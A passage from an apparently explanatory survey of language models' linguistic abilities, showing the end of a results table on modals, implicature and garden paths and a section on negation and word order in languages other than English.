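| "Probably", "might", "must" | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemma 4 31B | mostly not in the best models | partly, in GPT-4 | no |
| Trivial entailments | GPT-4 | yes, in GPT-3.5 | yes, in GPT-3.5 | yes |
| Implicature | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4 | mostly | often grew for "some" | for cancellation |
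| Understood subjects | Qwen3 14B | mostly not, once the option order was balanced | – | no |
| Illusions and garden paths | GPT-5 | – | mostly not for garden paths | yes |

### Languages other than English

Most of these results are for English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* says that research comparing prompts with probabilities has tested only English, but Hu and Levy also ran a small experiment in Mandarin.

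The broadest check on negation outside English is the Korean benchmark, on which 47 models also did worse when a sentence was negated. The difficulty is therefore not limited to English, but its cause may differ between languages. For example, the Spanish sentence "No vi nada" (literally "I didn't see nothing") has two negative words but expresses a single negation. A model that had learned from English logic problems that two negatives cancel out would misread it.

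The results could also depend on word order. In Gemma 3-12B, information passed from "not" to later words such as "the capital of" before it reached the answer. GPT-type models carry information only forwards through a text, and in Japanese and Korean the negation usually comes after the words it applies to, so a model has to combine them in some other way.
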